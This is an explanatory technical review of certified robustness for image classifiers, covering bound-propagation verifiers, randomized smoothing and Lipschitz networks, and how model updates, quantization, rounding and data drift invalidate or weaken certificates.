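# The cost of keeping certified robustness when deployed models and their data change

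## What certified robustness is and what a certificate covers

Certified robustness is a proven guarantee that small changes to an input cannot alter a machine-learning model's answer. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Two research groups described the effect independently in 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network scored one class 10.2 points above its nearest rival, which looks like a comfortable lead, but a change to the pixels of length about 0.07 erased it. On this scale, changing a single pixel value from zero to full intensity has length 1.

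A certified robustness guarantee applies to one version of a model, but operators keep changing their models. They retrain on new data, compress the network to fit a cheaper device, or replace it with a better one. The inputs change too. How these changes affect the guarantee depends on exactly what the proof covers.

### Distances, attacks and proofs

Two measures of a "small" change are in common use. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 2/255 lets every value change by up to two of its 255 steps. The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, so an attacker can concentrate the change in one place or spread it across many pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 distance of 1 allows a change of all 255 steps to one pixel, 25 steps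 to a hundred pixels, or 8 steps to a thousand.

Developers can test a model by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, and stronger attacks have later broken many defences that seemed sound. A network can also resist attacks well and still be hard to prove robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on adversarial examples and tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at an l-infinity distance of 2/255. The network still classified 72.41% of the test images correctly, but the verification program settled none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a second network of the same design to make its robustness easier to prove. It withstood the attacks on 68.39% of images and was proved robust on 65.08%, but its accuracy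 on unaltered images was 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the first network.

A certificate is a proof, or a statement true with a stated high probability, that one model's answer on one input is constant within a given distance of that input. That distance is the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a chosen radius. It is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly everywhere within that radius, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the second network's true share is between 65.08% and 68.39%.

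### Bound propagation, and splitting the hard cases

A verifier is a program that computes deterministic certificates. Most verifiers pass a whole range of inputs through the network at once. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates the simplest version on the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], their sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU of that sum lies in [0, 2], and y therefore lies in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative for these inputs. For a classifier, the verifier bounds the winning score's lead over each rival. If the lower bound on every lead is above zero across the whole allowed range of inputs, the verifier has a certificate.

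The ranges are safe but often too wide. Take y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x again in [−1, 1]. Each ReLU lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives y a range of [−0.5, 1.5] and the proof fails, although y never drops below 0.5. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, when they cannot both be large. Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the input range at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, the second ReLU is zero and y lies in [0.5, 1.5]. If x < 0, the first ReLU is zero and y lies in the same range. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every x in [−1, 1].

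Real verifiers do the same with units inside the network whose sign the bounds leave undecided. Splitting on these units is far more efficient than splitting the input region when the input has many dimensions, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). The search stops when every case has a positive lower bound, or when it finds an input that breaks the property. Since finitely many splits settle every unit, the verifier is complete, meaning that it answers every query given enough time. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially, and much of the progress has come from computing bounds faster within each case. For instance, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) carries the conditions that splits add (x − y ≥ 0, say) into fast bound propagation on graphics processors, where earlier verifiers had called a slow linear-programming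 solver.

Their work became part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that took first place in the field's 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines a query in that competition as a network, a property and a time limit. Certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit, because an input on which the verifier runs out of time counts as uncertified even if the model is robust there.

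### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow the computation layer by layer. Randomized smoothing ignores the inside of the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, asks the network for a label, repeats this many times and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen and his co-authors proved that if the top label wins a share of at least p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, the majority label cannot change within an l2 distance of

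R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28).

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all possible networks, the one whose top label loses votes fastest has a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the direction of movement. In that worst case, moving the input a distance d cuts the top label's share of the votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half exactly when d = R.

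Nobody can compute the true share for a neural network, so the method estimates it. In the standard set-up, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 fresh ones to count its votes, then take a 99.9% lower confidence bound on its share. If σ is 0.5 and the label gets 90,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.26, or about 0.63. The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. Even a unanimous vote only supports a bound of 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

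The short formula assumes that every remaining vote goes to a single rival. A fuller version, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), uses a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify inputs on which the top label has less than half the votes. For example, with p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the fuller version certifies a radius of 0.18, while the short formula certifies none.

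The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it could be applied to ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs, when no other method could. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

Papers on smoothing often condense such results into the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, counting zero for wrong or uncertified inputs. ACR can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always gives the same label, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 50 copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies it has the lower ACR, 0.750 against 0.756, but with 200 or more it has the higher ACR again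 (0.913 against 0.909 at 200). ACR behaves this way because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. An update could therefore raise a model's ACR while leaving it unable to certify any hard inputs. It is safer to compare old and new models by their certified accuracy at several radii, with the sample count held fixed.

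### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L times d. For a classifier with a known L, dividing the top score's lead over the runner-up by L√2 gives the certified l2 radius. The √2 is needed because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

Brau and colleagues also tested a network built to have L = 1 on the photograph where the ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within 0.07. This network certified a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only about 0.34. Even a large lead guarantees little robustness without a known limit on how fast it can shrink.

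Every ordinary feed-forward network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound, though usually one too large to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would turn a lead of 10.2 into a radius of 0.007. Designers therefore hold each layer to a constant of 1, for example by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal, and train the network to produce large leads under that restriction. Computing the certificate then takes a single ordinary run of the model. Attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite constant in their usual form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

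### Certified training is a separate job from certification

Certification computes certificates for a finished model. Certified training shapes the model beforehand so that more of its predictions can be certified. Melis and colleagues used the same architecture and verifier for two networks, and certified accuracy was roughly zero without certified training and 65.08% with it.

A model produced by certified training has no certificates until a verifier has checked its final weights. Early training methods minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by interval arithmetic. The best current methods mix that bound with the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack, and the mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does no harm, because the verifier checks the model after training.

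The work is divided differently between training and certification in the other two families. For smoothing, developers usually train the network on noisy images so that its predictions are consistent, and do the sampling later. For Lipschitz-bounded networks, nearly all the effort goes into training. In each case, an update can require repeating both training and certification. If the new weights come from ordinary training, re-certification (computing certificates again after the change) may run without errors but certify almost nothing.

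### What the proof is about

A certificate covers only the specific weights and architecture that were certified. For smoothing, it covers the classifier that votes over noisy copies of an input, using a specific network and noise level σ. A service that calls the same network once, without noise, has no certificate. A live system also votes with far fewer copies than the certification run used. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, even inside the certified radius, since the guarantee only rules out a different label.

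A certificate also covers a particular arithmetic, usually an idealised one. Verifiers tend to reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) identifies this mismatch as enough to void a guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change the result. With rounding downwards in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. The three researchers built networks that detect such differences and change behaviour in a chosen environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The attack requires control over the weights. For a network trained without such tampering, rounding should matter mainly where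 the proven lead is close to zero. Still, Szász and colleagues know of no verifier whose bounds are sound when the order of operations varies from run to run, as it does on much parallel hardware.

The certifier is also software and can have flaws. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one published tool for Lipschitz-bounded networks exposed serious ones. In a demonstration of these flaws, 98.42% of a digit-recognition test set was reported as certified at a radius within which attacks succeeded.

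Each certificate covers one input. Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, and how well it describes future inputs is an empirical question.

Last, a certificate covers one set of perturbations, which depends on the choice of distance. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work out how far a certificate in one distance carries over to another. The largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius r has radius r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of about 2.3/255. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same l2 radius guarantees about a third of one intensity step. Rotating or shifting the picture will usually move it outside either ball.

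### A wrong answer can have a certificate

None of these methods uses the true label, so if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that gives the same label everywhere with probability 0.75. It is useless, but smoothing certifies it at every input with a radius of 0.67σ. They add that an adversarial example can itself have a certificate, so a certificate on an incoming input is not evidence that the input is unaltered. They suspect that much certified robustness is security theatre.

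Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certificate of radius ε or more. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have given it the same label. The attack has therefore not changed the label, whether or not that label is correct. The operator cannot get ε or the correctness of the label from the certificate, because ε is an assumption about the attacker and checking correctness requires labelled data. Certified accuracy also depends on correctness, so operators cannot compute it on live traffic without labels.

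### Events that touch each part

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) warn in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* that guarantees may not hold after a network is quantized (its weights are stored at lower precision) or pruned (its least important weights are deleted). These are two of the routine changes to a deployed model that alter something its certificate depends on.

| What the guarantee depends on | Events that touch it |
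|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning, retraining, pruning, quantization |
| Architecture | Replacement by a newer or smaller network |
| Arithmetic | Quantization, new hardware, an updated numerical library |
| Input | Data drift: a change over time in the inputs that arrive |
| Set of perturbations | A new kind of attack, a change in image size or scaling |
| Correct answer (for certified accuracy only) | New labelling rules, a change in what a class means |

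## Finding out which model changes end a certificate

An updated model is a different function, which the old proof doesn't cover, but it may be at least as robust as the old one. The operator therefore has to check both whether the old proof still applies and whether the model is still robust. A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to check both by hand.

### Three updates to a linear classifier

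Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5. An l-infinity perturbation of size r can change each input value by up to r, so it can lower the score by at most 2r + r = 3r. The answer therefore stays "yes" up to a radius of 1.5/3 = 0.5. The application requires a radius of 0.4, so this input passes.

Retraining then changes the weights from (2, −1) to (2, −1.6). The score falls to 1.2 and the answer is still "yes", but the radius is now 1.2/3.6 = 0.33, which is too small. An attacker who can move each value by 0.4 can reach (0.6, 0.9), where the new model's score is −0.24 and the old model's was 0.3. A test that only compares the two models' answers on stored inputs would miss this failure.

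Other updates leave the model robust enough. With weights (2, −1.2), the radius shrinks to 1.4/3.2 = 0.44, which is still sufficient. With (2, −0.5), it grows to 1.75/2.5 = 0.70. The old proof no longer applies after any of the three updates, but only the model with weights (2, −1.6) has lost the required robustness.

### The margin rule

Recomputing the radius of a real network is expensive, so it helps to know when an update is too small to matter. Suppose a verifier has shown that the winning class leads every rival by at least m everywhere in the certified ball. Call m the certified margin. Suppose also that the update moves no output by more than η anywhere in that ball. At worst, the winning score falls by η and a rival's score rises by η, so

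new lead ≥ old lead − 2η ≥ m − 2η.

If m is greater than 2η, the new model gives the same answer throughout the ball, so the old proof and the bound on η together certify it at the same radius.

The linear classifier has a single score, which is the lead, so its margin only has to exceed η. Within a radius of 0.4, the old score is at least 1.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.3. Within that radius x₂ is at most 0.9, so η is 0.9 times the change in the second weight.

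| New weights | η within radius 0.4 | Is η below the margin of 0.3? | New radius | Robust at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1.2) | 0.18 | Yes | 0.44 | Yes |
| (2, −0.5) | 0.45 | No | 0.70 | Yes |
| (2, −1.6) | 0.54 | No | 0.33 | No |

The rule is safe but can be too strict. It rejects (2, −0.5), which made the classifier more robust, because η measures the size of the change but not its direction.

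Both m and η have to hold over the whole ball. The lead at the unperturbed input can be much larger than m, and comparing two models on sample inputs can only underestimate η. Differential verifiers compute a valid bound on η by tracking the difference between two networks. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) does this for networks with similar structure, such as an original and its compressed copy. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study pruned and retrained networks, and look for guarantees over large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen points. However, Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that differential verifiers assume exact arithmetic in both networks. For smoothed classifiers, the counterpart of η is disparity, the probability that the old and new models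 classify a noisy copy of the same input differently.

### The changes in order of size

| Change | Does the old proof lapse? | Is the model likely to stay robust? | What can the operator reuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, hardware or number format | Not for the ideal network; for the running program, yes, unless the verifier modelled its rounding | Yes at 32 bits, unless someone has tampered with the weights; less certain at 16 | The proof for the ideal network, plus a bound on rounding |
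| Quantization | Yes, unless the margin rule applies | Uncertain; certified accuracy can collapse | Old margins, with a bound on η |
| Pruning | Yes, unless the margin rule applies | Often, if the pruning is moderate | Old margins, and bounds for layers before the first pruned one |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, unless the margin rule applies | Depends on the training data and loss | Bounds for frozen early layers, and sometimes parts of the old proof |
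| Full retraining | Yes | Perhaps on average, but not input by input | The training recipe and verifier settings |
| New architecture | Yes | Perhaps on average, but not input by input | Test inputs and required radii; the old model as a teacher |
| Supplier's unannounced replacement | Yes, without the operator knowing | Unknown | Stored inputs and answers, to detect the change |

### A new compiler, processor or number format

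A new compiler, numerical library or processor does not change the weights, so the proof about the ideal network still holds, but the rounding may change. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that common exchange formats for networks hide floating-point types and numerical optimisations, so operators can easily overlook such a change.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard measured how much the choice of implementation affects whether a certificate holds. They took 32 certified images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and dimmed each image until a complete verifier could only just certify it. They then searched within the certified distance for images that the running network misclassified, using five implementations of the same computation in the software library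 PyTorch, and found one in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, they found one for 6 of the 32 images with one algorithm and for 25 with another on the same graphics processor. The dimmed images were deliberately borderline, so these figures don't describe ordinary inputs. A verifier with looser bounds certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the dimmed ones, which suggests that loose bounds leave some room for rounding errors.

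Murray tested whether that room is enough, using a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. On three ordinarily trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, an attack refuted no certificates at the standard radii and found counterexamples only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray then added a million to every bias in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and corrected for it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the attack now refuted 24 of those certificates. After the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, the attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a model that an operator has trained in-house, but a serious one for weights from an untrusted source.

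Even the batch size, the number of inputs processed at once, can change how a tampered network behaves. Szász and colleagues built a tampered network that scored 98.11% on MNIST in seven of eight environments. In the eighth, which processed one image at a time on a graphics processor with the Flux library, it scored 0.11%. With ten images at a time on the same processor and library, it scored 98.11% again. Six of the ten verifier set-ups they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour.

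Rounding in the certifier is a separate source of error. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples inside computed radii, with success rates of up to 15% on an MNIST network when they measured the perturbation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting a small amount from each radius does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the data and the model, and they could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards. Rounding can also invalidate smoothing certificates. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give a case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at 0.8. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed on quantized inputs and gave very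 similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested, so there is little reason not to use it.

For deterministic certificates, correcting for rounding can reduce certified accuracy more. Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball and subtracts this from the margin, which applies the margin rule by treating rounding as the model update. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 27.52%. The check takes milliseconds per image on a laptop, so operators can repeat it after every change of environment. But it assumes standard rounding rules and doesn't yet cover fused operations or specialised low-precision chips.

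Another option is to fix the environment. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one step size, s₀, and weights to multiples of another, s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any hardware.

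At 16 bits, Murray's search found counterexamples at radii thousands of times larger than at 32 bits. They reached about 0.009, which is still small compared with the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Neither the sound check nor the rival verifier certified anything at 16 bits. The rounding bounds had become too loose to prove robustness, but the networks may still have been robust.

### Quantization

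Quantization often applies to the values passed between layers as well as the weights. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) measured the effect on a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with SABR, a strong certified training method. When they ran α,β-CROWN on quantized copies, certified accuracy at an l-infinity distance of 8/255 fell from 35.13% to 12.11% at 16 bits and 1.12% with 8-bit integers. Ordinary accuracy fell much less, from 52.38% to 45.35% and 42.18%, so anyone monitoring only ordinary accuracy would have underestimated the loss in certified accuracy.

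Converting a network to 16 bits usually reduces its accuracy very little, so the seven-point loss here suggests an unusually harsh conversion, and other pipelines may do better. Part of the loss may also come from the converted networks being harder to verify rather than less robust.

Training can prepare a network for rounding. Xu and Singh trained another network against the worst small shifts in its weights, as a stand-in for rounding. Its certified accuracy at full precision was 2.5 points lower, at 32.65%, but was still 31.89% at 16 bits and 28.81% at 8 bits. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who expects to quantize later.

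Studies that test robustness with attacks instead of proofs report more favourable results. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work in which 8-bit models on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision originals, though the researchers had only tried existing attacks that ignore the hardware. According to *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found that robustness doesn't consistently rise or fall with the number of bits. A certificate for the 8-bit version of a network is therefore no evidence about its 16-bit or 4-bit version.

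To apply the margin rule, the operator needs a bound on the difference between the original and the quantized network over the whole ball. *QEBVerif* (2022) defines such a bound and shows why it must cover every quantized quantity. Quantizing only the weights of a toy network moves the output by at most 0.044, but quantizing the values between layers as well moves it by up to 0.067, so a bound that covered only the weights would be about a third too low.

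Comparing accuracy before and after a model change cannot replace this check. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with recourse, meaning small changes to a person's data that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. On a standard income data set, 12.1% of these changes no longer had their intended effect after the model was quantized with a method designed to preserve accuracy. The decision boundary had moved in places where the test set has few points, and robustness certificates also depend on where the boundary lies in those places.

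### Pruning

Setting a weight to zero can increase the radius or change the answer. In the linear example, setting the second weight to zero gives (2, 0), a score of 2 and a radius of 1, double the original. Setting the first to zero gives (0, −1), and the answer changes to "no".

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act by trial and error, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone never worsens a certified bound based on the network's sensitivity to its input. Later training can undo any gain from pruning by enlarging the remaining weights. A less sensitive model can also perform its task worse. On one simulated walking task, robustness rose at first, then collapsed when pruning went past 50%. Pruning can also make verification easier. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) reports generally higher certified robustness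 under branch and bound, because pruning tightened the bounds and made the splitting problem easier.

How much certified accuracy a network loses to pruning depends on what the developer removes. Xu and Singh pruned 70% of the SABR network that had 35.13% certified accuracy at 8/255. Removing the smallest individual weights in each layer left 31.73%, while removing whole structures, such as filters, across the network left 22.38%. Developers often prefer to remove whole structures because ordinary hardware runs the smaller network faster. At 50% pruning, the losses were small with both methods, which left 34.52% and 33.62% respectively. Xu and Singh got the figures for the pruned networks by running the verifier on them again.

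### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on new data. Even a short run can move the outputs by more than the margin rule allows. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan list fine-tuning among the events that can invalidate an earlier safety proof for a driving system, and they derive conditions under which engineers need to analyse only a small part of the changed network. In the simplest case, the early layers stay frozen, so the verifier's bounds for those layers remain valid for the same input region and only the later layers need new bounds.

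Whether a model stays robust after fine-tuning depends mainly on the fine-tuning objective. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned published CIFAR-10 models that already resisted l-infinity attacks of 8/255. One method used only unaltered images and rewarded agreement with an older model where that model had been right. In the worst case, 12 passes over the data cut the error on unaltered images from 12.89% to 5.35% but raised the error under attack from 40.65% to 84.05%. Over ten updates, the error under attack rose by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 when the fine-tuning included adversarial examples.

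A fine-tuned model's robustness also depends on the model it starts from. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, found that fine-tuned models inherit the weaknesses of an ordinary pre-trained base. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, trained new classifiers on a robust network's features, and these classifiers inherited its robustness. When they retrained the whole network, they needed techniques to stop it forgetting its earlier training.

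Those results concern attacks, but Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found something similar for certificates in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*. They pre-trained a model on a mixture of clean images and images with various levels of noise, and the model reached strong certified accuracy even after fine-tuning on clean images alone. The operator still has to sample votes again for every input, but may not need to repeat the noisy training.

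A fine-tuned model's robustness still needs to be measured even if its base model is robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, and reports a consistent trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness early in fine-tuning. This supports testing robustness during fine-tuning as well as at the end. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes keeping pre-trained models robust through fine-tuning as an open challenge.

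### Full retraining and new architectures

After full retraining, the new weights may have no useful relation to the old ones, so η would be small only by chance. A new architecture also removes the layer-by-layer correspondence that most differential verifiers rely on, and it may include parts that the old verifier can't handle. Smoothing is more convenient here because the same procedure works on any network, but none of the old votes can be reused.

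A model that is better on average can still be worse on particular inputs. Angioni and colleagues compared seven robust CIFAR-10 models, with different architectures and training methods, on 2,000 test images. They replaced each model with each of the others and counted the images that the old model classified correctly under attack but the new one did not. Even when the new model was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their robustness. In one replacement, the error under attack fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 6.3% of the images lost their robustness while 7.2% gained it.

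These results come from attacks, not certificates, so some of the "lost" images may never have been robust, and the new model may have weaknesses that the attack missed. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Still, disagreement between equally good models is a familiar problem. Yahyati and colleagues cite a body of research on models with similar accuracy that produce conflicting decisions about the same person.

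Angioni and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by adding a penalty during adversarial fine-tuning that pushes the new model's outputs towards the old model's wherever the old model resisted attack. On average, this cut the share of lost images by only 0.18 percentage points compared with swapping the models, although it also reduced ordinary errors by 1.62 points. The method limits the side effects of fine-tuning but hardly reduces the losses from replacing the model.

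The operator should therefore keep the certification results for each input. Two models that each have a certified accuracy of 65% might both be certified on as few as 30% of the test inputs. If some inputs matter more than others, such as stop signs or known malware, the operator should list every certificate that the new model loses and check those cases before deploying it.

### A supplier's unannounced replacement

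Some operators rely on a model that a supplier hosts, and the supplier may replace it without telling them. The replacement ends all the certificates, but the operators keep trusting them. Robustness could change as much as in any of the replacements above, or more if the supplier never trained the new model for it.

An operator who holds the weights can detect a change by comparing a cryptographic hash of the model file, and should also record the software version and hardware. With a hosted model, the only option is to send the same inputs regularly and compare the answers. Scores are much more informative than labels. In the linear example, the harmful update lowered the score at (1, 0.5) from 1.5 to 1.2 but didn't change the label. If the service returns only labels, the best test inputs are those close to the decision boundary, such as (0.6, 0.9), where the same update changed the answer.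 Small differences in scores may come from new hardware, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and even identical answers don't prove that the model is the same.

Deterministic verifiers need the weights, so the operator can't use them on a hosted model. Smoothing needs only answers to queries, but the supplier has to keep the model fixed during the run. Suppose the top label wins 95% of the noisy copies under the old model and 60% under the new one, and the supplier switches models halfway through the run. The combined share is 77.5%, which gives a radius of about 0.76σ before any allowance for sampling error, but the new model supports only 0.25σ.

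## Judging certified accuracy when the data drift

A model's certified accuracy on live traffic can fall even when its weights stay the same. Each certificate covers one model and one input, so the old certificates still hold, and the operator can get valid certificates for new images by running the same verifier or sampling procedure. But the certified accuracy measured on last year's test set may no longer describe today's images.

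Ignoring sampling error, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 gives an input a certified radius of at least 0.5 if the base classifier assigns the same label to at least Φ(1), or 84.1%, of the input's noisy copies. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is therefore the share of inputs for which the correct label reaches 84.1%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the share passing such a cut-off depends on the data set as well as the model. If the incoming images become slightly harder, so that the base classifier labels only 80% of each image's noisy copies correctly, the smoothed classifier still classifies every image correctly, with a certified radius of 0.42, but its certified accuracy at 0.5 is zero.

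### Inputs, class frequencies and correct answers

Data drift can change the inputs. Suppose a road-sign classifier has a certified accuracy of 80% on clear photographs and 30% on foggy ones. If a tenth of the photographs are foggy, its overall certified accuracy is 75%. In a month when half are foggy, it falls to 55%.

Class frequencies can also change while each class looks the same. Suppose a malware detector has a certified accuracy of 90% on harmless files and 40% on malicious ones. A test set with equal numbers of both gives 65%, but a live stream with 10% malicious files gives 85%. If the malicious share rises to 30%, the figure drops to 75%. The operator can calculate the new figure without certifying anything again by weighting each class's old certified accuracy by its new frequency.

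Finally, the correct answers can change. If a security company reclassifies a certain kind of advertising software as malicious, a detector that called it harmless will still do so, with the same certified radii. Those answers are now wrong even though their certificates remain valid. If such software makes up 8% of the traffic and all of it was certified at the chosen radius, certified accuracy falls by 8 percentage points.

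A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers is usually called concept drift, a definition that *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) credits to Gama and colleagues. Other researchers use the term for any gradual change in the data, so readers have to check which meaning a study uses.

| What changes | Effect on radii and abstentions | How to bring certified accuracy up to date |
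|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Often visible, if the model finds the new inputs harder or easier | Certify and label a fresh sample |
| Class frequencies | Visible if some classes have larger radii than others | Reweight the old figures for each class |
| Correct answers | None | Score the existing certificates against new labels |

### What an operator can watch without labels

Certified radii and abstentions can be computed without knowing the correct answer, so an operator can log both on live traffic. Smoothing and complete verification are usually too slow to run on every input, so an operator using them would certify a random sample.

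The log can be compared with the original test run only if both use the same noise level, confidence level and number of copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* estimates how much limiting the number of copies reduces certified accuracy. Under its assumptions, and averaged over possible cut-offs, the reduction with n copies is at most about z/√n, where z is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. This limit is about 1 percentage point with 100,000 copies and 10 points with 1,000. An operator who checks live traffic with 1,000 copies and compares the result with a test run of 100,000 could easily mistake the difference for drift.

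The figures also vary by chance. If the true abstention rate is 10%, a sample of 1,000 inputs will usually give a rate within two percentage points of that, but a sample of 100 can be off by six. A rise from 10% to 15% is therefore clear in the larger sample but easy to miss in the smaller one.

Abstentions can explain a large part of a fall in certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares noise of equal strength in all directions with noise shaped to the expected attacks. On one data set, the classifier abstained on 44% to 68% of inputs with the first kind of noise and on 8% to 14% with the second. A 60-point gap in abstentions accounted for most of a 72-point gap in certified accuracy. On another data set, RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy was also low because the smoothed classifier was right on only 30% to 42% of inputs,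 even before abstentions. Tracking abstentions alone would have missed those errors. The paper's comparison is between types of noise and does not involve drift, but abstentions and errors can also lower certified accuracy over time.

Some services always return a label, even when the smoothing procedure would abstain. Their operators should still count the abstentions, because leaving them out overstates the guarantee, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes.

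Unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily cause more abstentions, because a network can be confident about an object it has never seen. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) tests this with pictures of telephones and keyboards, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. It reports that a smoothed classifier handles such pictures better when the underlying network can mark its answers as uncertain and the vote takes those marks into account.

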